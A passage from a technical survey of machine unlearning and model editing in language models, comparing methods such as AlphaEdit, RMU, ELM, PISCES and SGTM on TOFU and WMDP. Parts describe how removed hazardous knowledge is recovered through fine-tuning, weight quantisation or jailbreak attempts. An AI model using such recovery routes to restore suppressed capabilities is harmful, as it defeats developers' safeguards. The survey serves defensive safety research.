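| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On real facts, AlphaEdit removed more of the targeted knowledge than gradient difference and preserved more of the rest. Its removal also held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions, with overlap rising from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model on both the real facts and the contracts. On the contracts, AlphaEdit erased three-quarters of what it should have preserved, and refusal training did best.

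Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing is better suited to pretrained knowledge. A simpler explanation is that AlphaEdit protects keys taken from general text, which contains nothing about these contracts. When the researchers used AlphaEdit to delete 40 contract answers instead of 20, the model retained only 0.01 of the remaining, closely related contract answers but still scored 0.73 on real-world facts.

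This explanation doesn't cover the result in another model, Mistral-7B, where the same 40 deletions also left a score of 0.02 on real-world facts. KL minimisation and refusal training had access to a retain set, but they still lost nearly all the retained contracts in Llama 2 when the forget set grew to 40. Among the methods that forgot much, only gradient difference kept most of them.

The advantage on pretrained facts is also less certain than it looks. In Mistral, gradient difference reduced the overlap to zero on the real facts it was meant to remove and kept an overlap of 0.52 on the others, while AlphaEdit left 0.26 and kept 0.66. Li and colleagues score each method by adding retained overlap to one minus forgotten overlap, and gradient difference scored higher, 1.52 to 1.40. In Llama 3.1, gradient difference left an overlap of 0.97 on the facts it was meant to remove, which suggests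 that it had barely trained the model. Li and colleagues took their learning rates from the paper that introduced PISTOL. Those rates may suit contracts better than real facts, which would explain some of the difference between the two halves of the table. AlphaEdit may also have been at a disadvantage, since they estimated the statistics of its keys from only 1,000 samples to save computation.

ROME and MEMIT no longer collapsed when Li and colleagues used query merging, which joins several questions into one edit with a shared refusal. With 80 facts to forget, joined in groups of five, ROME scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632. AlphaEdit scored 1.636 and gradient difference 1.596. A gap of about 0.03 over gradient difference on so few questions is too small to rank the methods.

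A model can also have a low overlap score while retaining some of the answer. Li and colleagues measured the share of correct-answer tokens that were among the model's 100 most probable tokens. After AlphaEdit had removed 20 contract answers from Mistral, the overlap was only 0.05, but 47 per cent of the correct tokens were still in the top 100, compared with 55 per cent for the contracts it was meant to keep. The replies were not always sensible either. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, a model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago", and one trained with gradient difference stated where Jane Austen was born, which gave away the answer.

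### Passing the forgetting test with a damaged model

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used TOFU's full procedure on Llama 2 7B, with 10 per cent of the questions set to be forgotten. They tested ROME, WISE and IKE with three kinds of replacement answer: the word "dummy", a plausible wrong answer, and an evasive reply that changed the subject. The table shows the two settings that passed the forgetting test and some that failed.

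| Method | Forget quality (p) | Utility | Overlap, to forget | Overlap, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.614 | 0.408 | 0.976 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.041 | 0.089 |
| IKE, wrong answers | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.290 |
| WISE, "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.610 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.001 | 0.589 | 0.002 | 0.466 |
| Refusal training | below 0.001 | 0.538 | 0.053 | 0.773 |

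ROME passed the test of forgetting and every unlearning baseline failed it, so Hossain and Kagal conclude that editing can beat unlearning at forgetting. But the edited model's utility was 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference model, and it could no longer answer most questions about the authors it was meant to remember. Such damage would be expected after hundreds of ROME edits to one model. When the target was a wrong or evasive answer, the edited model produced no output for many questions, and changing the settings didn't help.

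ROME's pass is weak evidence of forgetting. The reference model had never seen the forgotten authors, yet its overlap on them was 0.408, because a reasonable guess repeats much of the question's wording. ROME's overlap of 0.041 is therefore a sign of damage rather than ignorance. Gradient difference failed because its average truth ratio exceeded the reference model's, 0.822 compared with 0.674, even though it produced almost none of the old answers and kept far more utility than ROME. A developer concerned about leaks would probably prefer gradient difference.

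Refusal training is a clearer example of suppression. The model hardly ever produced the old answers because it had learned to say something else first, but its score on a measure of the probability it gave them was still 0.848, compared with 0.148 for the reference model.

IKE passed with much less damage, but only when its examples were in the prompt. WISE preserved nearly all of the model's utility because its edits did not take effect when the model wrote free text, so the model still gave its old answers.

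### ZeroUnlearn on short facts and longer answers

Lin and colleagues tested the gradient-descent version of ZeroUnlearn, which is meant for larger sets of facts. They deleted 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and scored how much of each old answer remained. The unedited model scored 22.1. MEMIT reduced this to 13.8, AlphaEdit to 1.4 and ZeroUnlearn to zero. Accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell, from 20.6 to 17.8 with MEMIT, 15.7 with AlphaEdit and 12.4 with ZeroUnlearn. Gradient ascent also removed the old answers completely, but it reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts to zero and raised perplexity from 13 to over 1,000.

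The same methods achieved far less on two other sets of questions. On zsRE, the score for old answers fell only from 33.8 to 27.7 with AlphaEdit and 25.3 with ZeroUnlearn. On the first of three difficulty levels in RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, it fell from 39.7 to 35.7 with ZeroUnlearn and to 35.9 with NPO when NPO trained every weight. Only gradient ascent made a large difference, and it again wrecked the model.

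Answer length may explain part of the contrast. Many CounterFact answers are a single token, so an edit that blocks that token blocks the whole answer. If an edit blocks only the first token of a longer answer, the model may still predict the remaining tokens if the prompt supplies the first.

ROME had almost no effect in this study, leaving a score of 21.9 on CounterFact. Lin and colleagues edited middle layers because changing the early ones harmed the model, but their causal tracing had found the subject's strongest effects in the early layers. ROME takes its key from the subject, so editing middle layers may have made it less effective. NPO may have had too little training, since the score was still about 17 and perplexity had barely changed after an attempt to remove 50 CounterFact facts. Both methods do much better in other studies, so rankings from a single study deserve little weight.

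### GROM: an editor's formula with a penalty

Batorski and colleagues' method, GROM, combines the two approaches. It computes a change P to a feed-forward layer's output matrix in one step, as MEMIT does, but the aim is to make the old answer less likely without writing a new one. If K_f holds keys from the forget set and K_r keys from the retain set, GROM minimises

a‖PK_r‖² + b‖PK_f − D‖² + μ‖P‖²

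The first term keeps outputs for the retain set unchanged, the second moves outputs for the forget set by the chosen amounts D, and the third limits the size of the change. The numbers a, b and μ set the balance. The solution is

P = bDK_fᵀ(aK_rK_rᵀ + bK_fK_fᵀ + μI)⁻¹

This is close to MEMIT's formula, with the retain set in place of general text. GROM takes a key at every token of the answer, not only at the end of the subject's name. Each column of D points away from the direction that raises the correct next token's score, and GROM multiplies it by

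α = max(0, 1 − the token's frequency in the retain set / its frequency in the forget set)

A word such as "the", equally common in both sets, gets a weight near zero, while an invented author's surname gets a weight near one. Without these weights, the method's overall score on TOFU fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

The table gives results for forgetting 5 per cent of TOFU in Llama 2 7B. Overlap, probability and extraction strength are all measured on the forget set. Extraction strength is the share of an old answer that the model completes correctly when given the beginning.

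| Method | Overlap | Probability | Extraction strength | Utility | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.62 | – |
| Reference model | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.62 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
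| ROME | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| GROM | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.8 |

AlphaEdit scored very well on overlap and utility, the two kinds of measure that favoured it in Li and colleagues' tests on real facts, but its extraction strength was 0.92, almost the same as before the edit. The edit had changed how the model began its reply, but the model could still produce nearly all of the old answer when given the start of that answer. In a smaller Llama model that had to forget 10 per cent of the questions, AlphaEdit reduced extraction strength much further, from 0.71 to 0.19, but utility fell from 0.60 to 0.50.

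ROME did far less damage here than in Hossain and Kagal's study. One likely reason is that Batorski and colleagues gave every editor statistics on the keys from the retain set. This supports the simpler explanation for AlphaEdit's losses on PISTOL, because editors seem to spare neighbouring facts better when they are given data on which ones to protect. For AlphaEdit, that protection may also have blocked much of the deletion. If questions about retained authors and authors to be forgotten produce similar keys, a projection that protects facts about the first group leaves little room to change facts about the second.

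SimNPO gave a better overall balance than any of the four existing editors in both TOFU settings, and it also left less unwanted text than AlphaEdit in the LACUNA experiments. GROM scored higher still, at 0.79 overall compared with 0.73 for SimNPO. However, the reference model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, scored only 0.71. The overall score therefore favours methods that suppress answers more than a model without that knowledge would.

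### Wins without a retraining test

The main results of these four studies don't include a test of whether fine-tuning restores the deleted facts. Li and colleagues tried rephrased questions, and Lin and colleagues added a plot of internal vectors. Batorski and colleagues came closest to a recovery test by quantising their models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Earlier work had found that quantising can restore forgotten text, apparently because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding cancelled the change.

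Batorski and colleagues used the MUSE benchmark, in which a model has to forget the text of the Harry Potter novels while keeping what it learned from a fan wiki. After SimNPO, the model scored zero for reproducing passages word for word, but its score jumped to 72.5 when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. The original model scored 94.5, also at four bits. GROM's score rose only from 2.4 to 2.9, and Batorski and colleagues conclude that GROM removes the content from the weights. The result shows that GROM's change is too large for rounding to undo, but a change that strongly suppressed the text without removing it would also survive rounding. The researchers couldn't run the existing editors on this benchmark, so it is unknown whether ROME or AlphaEdit would pass.

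There is also direct reason to doubt that GROM removes the facts. On TOFU with Llama 2, it edited only the last six of 32 layers, so the first 26 process a question exactly as they did before. If the answer could be decoded from those layers' activations before the edit, it still can be.

GROM's test on zsRE, which used Lin and colleagues' own procedure, is an even clearer case. By the usual scores, GROM's deletion was the best in the comparison. The score for old answers in Llama 3.2 fell from 32.8 to 3.5, compared with 27.9 for ZeroUnlearn, and accuracy on neighbouring facts stayed the same. Yet in this test GROM changed no feed-forward layers, only the matrix that turns the final vector into word probabilities. Restoring the original matrix brings back exactly the old answers.

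Winning these comparisons therefore shows that a method suppresses answers to the tested prompts with less damage to other knowledge. The held-out relearning test could show whether the method does more than that, and TOFU would suit this test well because its fictional authors were invented separately.

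## Removing a whole dangerous subject

The methods in these comparisons mostly worked from a list of facts or questions. A developer who wants to remove the parts of biology useful for weapons from a model has no such list. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, point out that to erase even one concept, such as uranium, a fact editor would need every relation the model has learned about it.

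Dangerous subjects also overlap with useful science. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists research on viral vectors, viruses adapted to carry genes into cells, as an emerging risk, but this research also benefits gene therapy. A model may also be able to reconstruct some of the deleted knowledge. A deleted laboratory step may follow from general biology, which the developer wants to keep, much as a deleted family relationship can follow from the relationships that remain.

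### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods of removing it. Experts wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668.

Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would be risky, so the benchmark asks about knowledge close to it. Some questions cover research a weapons designer would need first, such as work on making pathogens more transmissible. Others cover single components of an attack, or topics just short of the most sensitive ones. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. A model with 7 billion weights scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions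 seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge after unlearning, because the developer has altered the model to lower the score. A score of 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, may then mean only that the model can't use knowledge its weights still hold.

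Models can also exploit shortcuts in WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, prepared a subset of the biology questions designed to limit this, along with a fill-in-the-blank version. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* notes that some WMDP questions test skills rather than facts. Those questions don't suit the held-out relearning test.

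### How RMU scrambles a subject

In the same paper, Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), now one of the standard unlearning methods. It needs text about the subject but no list of facts. For biology they used the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity they used passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. RMU works as follows:

1. Choose a layer ℓ, usually an early one, and a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed throughout.
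2. Run the model on hazardous text and push its internal vector after layer ℓ, at every token, towards c·u, where c is a fixed number.
3. Run the model on ordinary text and keep the same vectors close to those of an unaltered copy.

If h(t) is the vector at token t in the model being trained and h₀(t) is the vector in the copy, the loss is

Loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary tokens

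The number α, which Li and colleagues set between 350 and 1,600, controls how strongly training protects ordinary text. An earlier version of their method pushed the vectors in a direction meant to represent a novice. They found that the benefit came from making the vectors longer, so they switched to a random direction.

RMU changes only the feed-forward weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, because Li and colleagues hold that feed-forward layers encode the model's knowledge. In Zephyr-7B they chose ℓ = 7, so training altered these weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. RMU is therefore a targeted change to a few feed-forward layers, close to where MEMIT usually works. In key-value terms, it makes these layers return meaningless values for keys that come from hazardous text.

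*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this disrupts the model's answers. Later layers receive nearly the same random vector whatever the question, so their scores for possible next words become partly random. The model's confidence in its next words falls, and it writes wrong answers or nonsense. Dang and colleagues also found that RMU works less well in middle and late layers, because the vectors there are often longer than c and training fails to converge. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets c according to the length of the original vectors and works in most layers.

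The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the last three rows show scores on parts of it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
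| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The overall MMLU score hardly changed, but both models' scores on introductory virology fell to about chance. This is partly because the retain set was general Wikipedia text, which contained little to distinguish safe virology from dangerous virology. Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of safe biology papers but did not use it, because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. When the two contained similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose.

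Removing a subject can damage knowledge of related subjects, and this doesn't only happen with weapons-related ones. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent. Removing economics did less damage, lowering accuracy on econometrics from 45.6 to 41.2 per cent.

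The evidence that RMU removes knowledge is mixed. Probes trained on the internal vectors of the altered models did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated jailbreak that needed fewer than 50 steps to get an answer from the original Yi-34B got only gibberish from the altered version after 2,500 steps, though the researchers tried it on only two questions. But RMU leaves every layer after ℓ unchanged, so facts stored there would survive. While those layers received noise as input, the facts would have no effect and probes would not detect them. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and further training on cybersecurity text restored the scores.

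### ELM: answering like a novice

RMU specifies what a model's internal vectors should look like but not how the model should answer. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the answers. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), compares the model's predictions when the prompt says that the writer is an expert in bioweapons with its predictions when the prompt says that the writer is a novice. It then trains the model towards

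P_new(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

where P(x) is the probability of the next token x without either description, and η sets the strength of the change. Suppose that a technical term normally has a probability of 0.10, which rises to 0.20 for an expert and falls to 0.02 for a novice. With η = 1, its new weight is 0.10 × 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.01, before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A word such as "the", about equally likely from both writers, keeps roughly its old probability.

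ELM makes the change by training low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the weights of the early layers. A second loss term preserves predictions on a retain set, and a third keeps smaller models' writing fluent.

In Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU had almost the same effect on WMDP scores, but the model wrote more fluently about the erased subject after ELM. In the chat version of Llama 3 8B, ELM reduced accuracy on WMDP biology from 71.3 to 32.2 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for RMU, and lowered MMLU scores less. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, ELM reduced accuracy from 82.4 to about 32 per cent.

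The objective still specifies only what the model writes. The original model could imitate both a novice and an expert, so the edited model can imitate a novice and still have the knowledge it would need to imitate an expert.

### PISCES: editing part of a value

Gur-Arieh and colleagues return to the values of individual neurons. One value can mix several concepts, so their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to split values into features and changes only those that belong to the unwanted concept.

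1. Split the values. An autoencoder trained on a feed-forward layer's outputs can also be applied to the values, because each output is a weighted sum of them. For neuron i, vᵢW_enc gives the amount of every feature in the value vᵢ.
2. Find the concept's features. PISCES lists the words that each feature makes most and least likely, and keeps features whose lists contain several words linked to the concept. A person then checks them. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature for "Greek" and "Greece" but rejected one that also covered Italians and Egyptians.
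3. Select values. If m̂ is the largest amount of a chosen feature in any value, PISCES edits every value that contains at least τm̂ of it, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. Reverse the feature. In those values, PISCES replaces the feature's amount with −μm̂. It flips the sign for neurons that are usually negative when the concept comes up, because the edit would otherwise promote the concept.
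5. Convert the altered features back into a vector with W_dec and write it into the output matrix in place of vᵢ.

Suppose m̂ is 2, τ is 0.5 and μ is 10. Every value with at least 1 unit of the feature then gets −20 units, and values below that threshold stay unchanged. The researchers tried μ from 4 to 50, so PISCES makes these neurons push strongly against the concept rather than just removing it from them.

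The researchers erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, from the chat versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They tried 100 settings for each method and concept. In the table, 100 per cent is the original model's score. "Similar subjects" covers questions on related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the erased concept is Harry Potter.

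| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 57.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
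| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 102.3% |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

In Gemma, PISCES, ELM and MEMIT suppressed the concept about equally well, with differences smaller than the margins of error, but PISCES did far less damage to knowledge of similar subjects. In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost the same until the researchers retrained the models. MEMIT and AlphaEdit preserved related knowledge poorly in Gemma, which supports the view that fact editors are poorly suited to removing whole concepts.

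For the last column, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on articles about the concept, after filtering out sentences that seemed to answer a test question. In Llama, PISCES resisted this retraining much better than the other methods. In Gemma, MEMIT did equally well, but it had also badly damaged the model, which may have made the model harder to retrain. Even with PISCES, accuracy rose from 14.3 to 51.5 per cent in Gemma and from 7.7 to 65.4 per cent in Llama. Some of this increase may be due to inference, because facts about one concept are often related. The rest is most likely because much of the concept was still in the weights.

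PISCES also depends heavily on the autoencoder. After editing, Gemma kept 40.0 per cent of its original accuracy on pornography. It kept 36.8 per cent on uranium, because the available features represented nuclear topics in general. For guns the features were good, and accuracy fell to 8.0 per cent, but PISCES had to edit 17 of them, and performance on similar subjects dropped to 64.5 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say their method of finding features is less reliable in early layers, which is a serious gap if models look facts up in the early feed-forward layers. PISCES doesn't edit attention either. It took less computation than RMU or ELM, but that comparison excludes the large amount of computation needed to train the autoencoders.

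A model's inability to name Draco Malfoy's father is also weak evidence that editing can remove weapons science. Everyday concepts have distinctive vocabularies, but a hazardous protocol may use almost no words that harmless protocols don't. Uranium is the closest of the 11 concepts to a weapons subject, and it was one of the two hardest to erase. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a different method on WMDP itself, based on null-space projection, the idea behind AlphaEdit. In Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, the method lowered biology and cybersecurity scores further than RMU did and kept MMLU scores slightly higher. These are multiple-choice results, so they don't show whether the knowledge can be recovered.

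### When subjects share internal structure

All these methods damage nearby knowledge to some degree. One explanation is entanglement, where the model uses much of the same internal structure for the dangerous subject and for the knowledge it should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by training models that differed in how entangled biology was with everything else.

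They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In every block they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They then used a technique called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which treats three groups of articles differently:

- Biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text, can change only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
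- The remaining articles train all the weights as usual.

One model never used SGTM, and the others used it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. Longer use of SGTM meant less entanglement between biology and other topics, according to three measures of the distance between the models' internal vectors for them. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 per cent.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without treating the reserved weights differently from the others. They compared the models once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the least entangled models showed about a quarter as much damage to other topics as the model without SGTM. The third method moves the weights as far as possible from their starting point while training on the retain set. With this method, the least entangled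 models still showed about three-quarters as much damage, and the margins of error overlapped.

The results for medicine, chemistry and environmental science are more relevant to dangerous subjects, because these fields are the closest to biology. Gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models. RMU showed no clear pattern, perhaps because it damaged all of these models so little that a difference was hard to detect.

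The researchers acknowledge that SGTM does more than reduce entanglement. It also concentrates biology in known weights, so the experiment can't completely separate the two effects. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model, which makes this better evidence than earlier comparisons between different forget sets. The results suggest that some of the damage from unlearning is determined during pretraining.

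### Filtering the training data

A developer who controls pretraining can leave out the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with weapons-related biology, training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 relevant papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. A small text classifier could examine the rest and return harmless documents to the data.

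The stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the latter figure to 4.96 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did poorly on hazardous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than the post-training safeguards they tested. Those safeguards included circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts internal vectors on harmful text. The filtered models' resistance is strong evidence that they mostly lacked the knowledge, since an attacker had to teach it to them.

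But the models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, and imperfect filters discard harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

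### Confining a subject and then deleting it

Shilov and colleagues developed SGTM to remove knowledge by setting all the weights reserved for it to zero after training. The key-value picture seemed to make this kind of deletion possible, but SGTM determines where the knowledge is stored during training instead of searching for it afterwards. SGTM builds on gradient routing, an earlier method that also steers what a network learns from chosen training examples into chosen parts of the network.

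SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that labelling mistakes do less damage. If a filter misses a biology passage, the passage trains the whole model. Under SGTM, an unlabelled passage can change any weight, but it mostly changes those reserved for the unwanted subject, apparently because they already specialise in similar text. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove the Spanish. As the share of unlabelled Spanish stories grew, filtering quickly lost its effect, while SGTM lost it more slowly. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

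They also used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of performance on other topics, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

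The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text until they predicted it as well as an ordinary model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Wikipedia's biology articles amount to about 137 million tokens, based on Wybitul and colleagues' figures for the same kind of training set. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as an ordinary model sees in training.

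This is consistent with the finding that knowing a fact's location gave unlearning no detectable advantage. In that experiment, the researchers trained the weights at the correct location to produce different outputs. SGTM instead deletes such weights. This works because the rest of the model has learned to function without them.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by adding small extra feed-forward modules to every layer, one for each sensitive category of data. The developer can switch each module on or off, and could turn on the biology module only for vetted virologists. A developer who publishes the weights could leave that module out.

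The evidence comes mostly from small models. According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), earlier work on gradient routing used models with at most 5 billion weights. Its own experiments use models with up to 32 billion, but they route new learning into modules added to a finished model, so they can't confine what the model learned in pretraining. To confine a dangerous subject, a developer has to choose it before pretraining begins.

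## What later fine-tuning undoes

Few models stay unchanged after an edit, because companies fine-tune them for new tasks and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Suppose a developer has edited a model to answer "I don't know" when asked where the Space Needle is. Fine-tuning may weaken the refusal so that the model answers "Portland", or it may bring back "Seattle". Either result is a failure if the goal was to correct a fact, but if the goal was to delete it, the edit has failed only if "Seattle" returns.

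### When the new answer fades

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, made up to 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two Llama models, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material, mostly commonsense questions. Some runs trained all the weights. Others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, or a variant called DoRA. The study covers 254 configurations in all. Besides the usual success rate, it reports

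edit flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning but not after / edits that worked before

The success rate can understate how many edits fine-tuning undoes, because fine-tuning also makes some failed edits start working, perhaps by erasing other edits that had interfered with them. If 10 of 100 working edits fail and 8 previously failed edits start to work, the number of working edits falls by only 2, but the flip ratio is 10 per cent.

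Most edited models lost some of their edits after fine-tuning. In GPT-J, fine-tuning undid about a quarter of AlphaEdit's successful edits on zsRE. AlphaEdit generally lost more edits than MEMIT. After 100 zsRE edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.4 percentage points and MEMIT's by 9.7, and the gap was wider after 10,000 edits.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's safeguard may make its edits easy for fine-tuning to overwrite. To protect other facts, AlphaEdit writes its edits in directions that those facts hardly use. Changes in those directions have little effect on the model's other outputs, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalise overwriting the edits.

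This explanation is incomplete. Plain gradient descent changes an output matrix only along the keys that the training text produces, so those changes can damage the edits only if the keys overlap with the directions the edits were written in. They may overlap, because AlphaEdit's free directions come from a sample of Wikipedia facts, and commonsense questions may produce quite different keys. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers, so that the subject's key no longer matches the one the edit was written for.

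Whether edits survive also depends on which layers are fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2. When they fine-tuned every layer, 98 per cent of the edits held, compared with 72 per cent when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers and 66 per cent when they fine-tuned only the edited ones. They suggest that training fewer layers forces each one to change more. The 98 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their main results for the same model, editor and number of edits, where at least a third of the edits failed.

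### What replaces a lost edit

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model may return to its original answer or give a different one. Cheng and colleagues report examples of both. A model edited to place the origin of an Indian television series in Poland went back to "India" after fine-tuning. Another, edited to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia, changed to "London", although its original answer was "Paris".

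They don't count how often each outcome occurred, but their layer experiment gives a rough idea. It used CounterFact, where an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. When only 66 per cent of edits held, the original answer was at least as probable as the new one in the other 34 per cent, though a third answer may have ranked above both.

Wen and Zhang (2025) followed the answers more closely in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well, using ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute edits. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web pages, other facts, film reviews or instructions. They removed any training text that shared significant words with the tested facts, so the fine-tuning data couldn't directly teach the right answers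 or contradict the edits.

Edited facts generally faded faster than a comparison set of 100 facts from pretraining. Editing reduced recall of the pretrained facts from 100 to about 80 per cent, but fine-tuning hardly lowered it further. The edited models lost more of the new answers even though they had given them a probability of over 99 per cent, compared with around 60 per cent for the pretrained answers. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining spreads a fact over many layers and phrasings, while an edit concentrates it in one place.

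When a ROME edit faded during training on web pages, the model usually gave a third, related answer and rarely returned to the original. For example, GPT-2 XL originally named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 0.26. ROME changed the answer to Apple, with a probability of 0.99. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the most probable answers were Intel at 0.25, Nokia at 0.15 and Google at 0.08.

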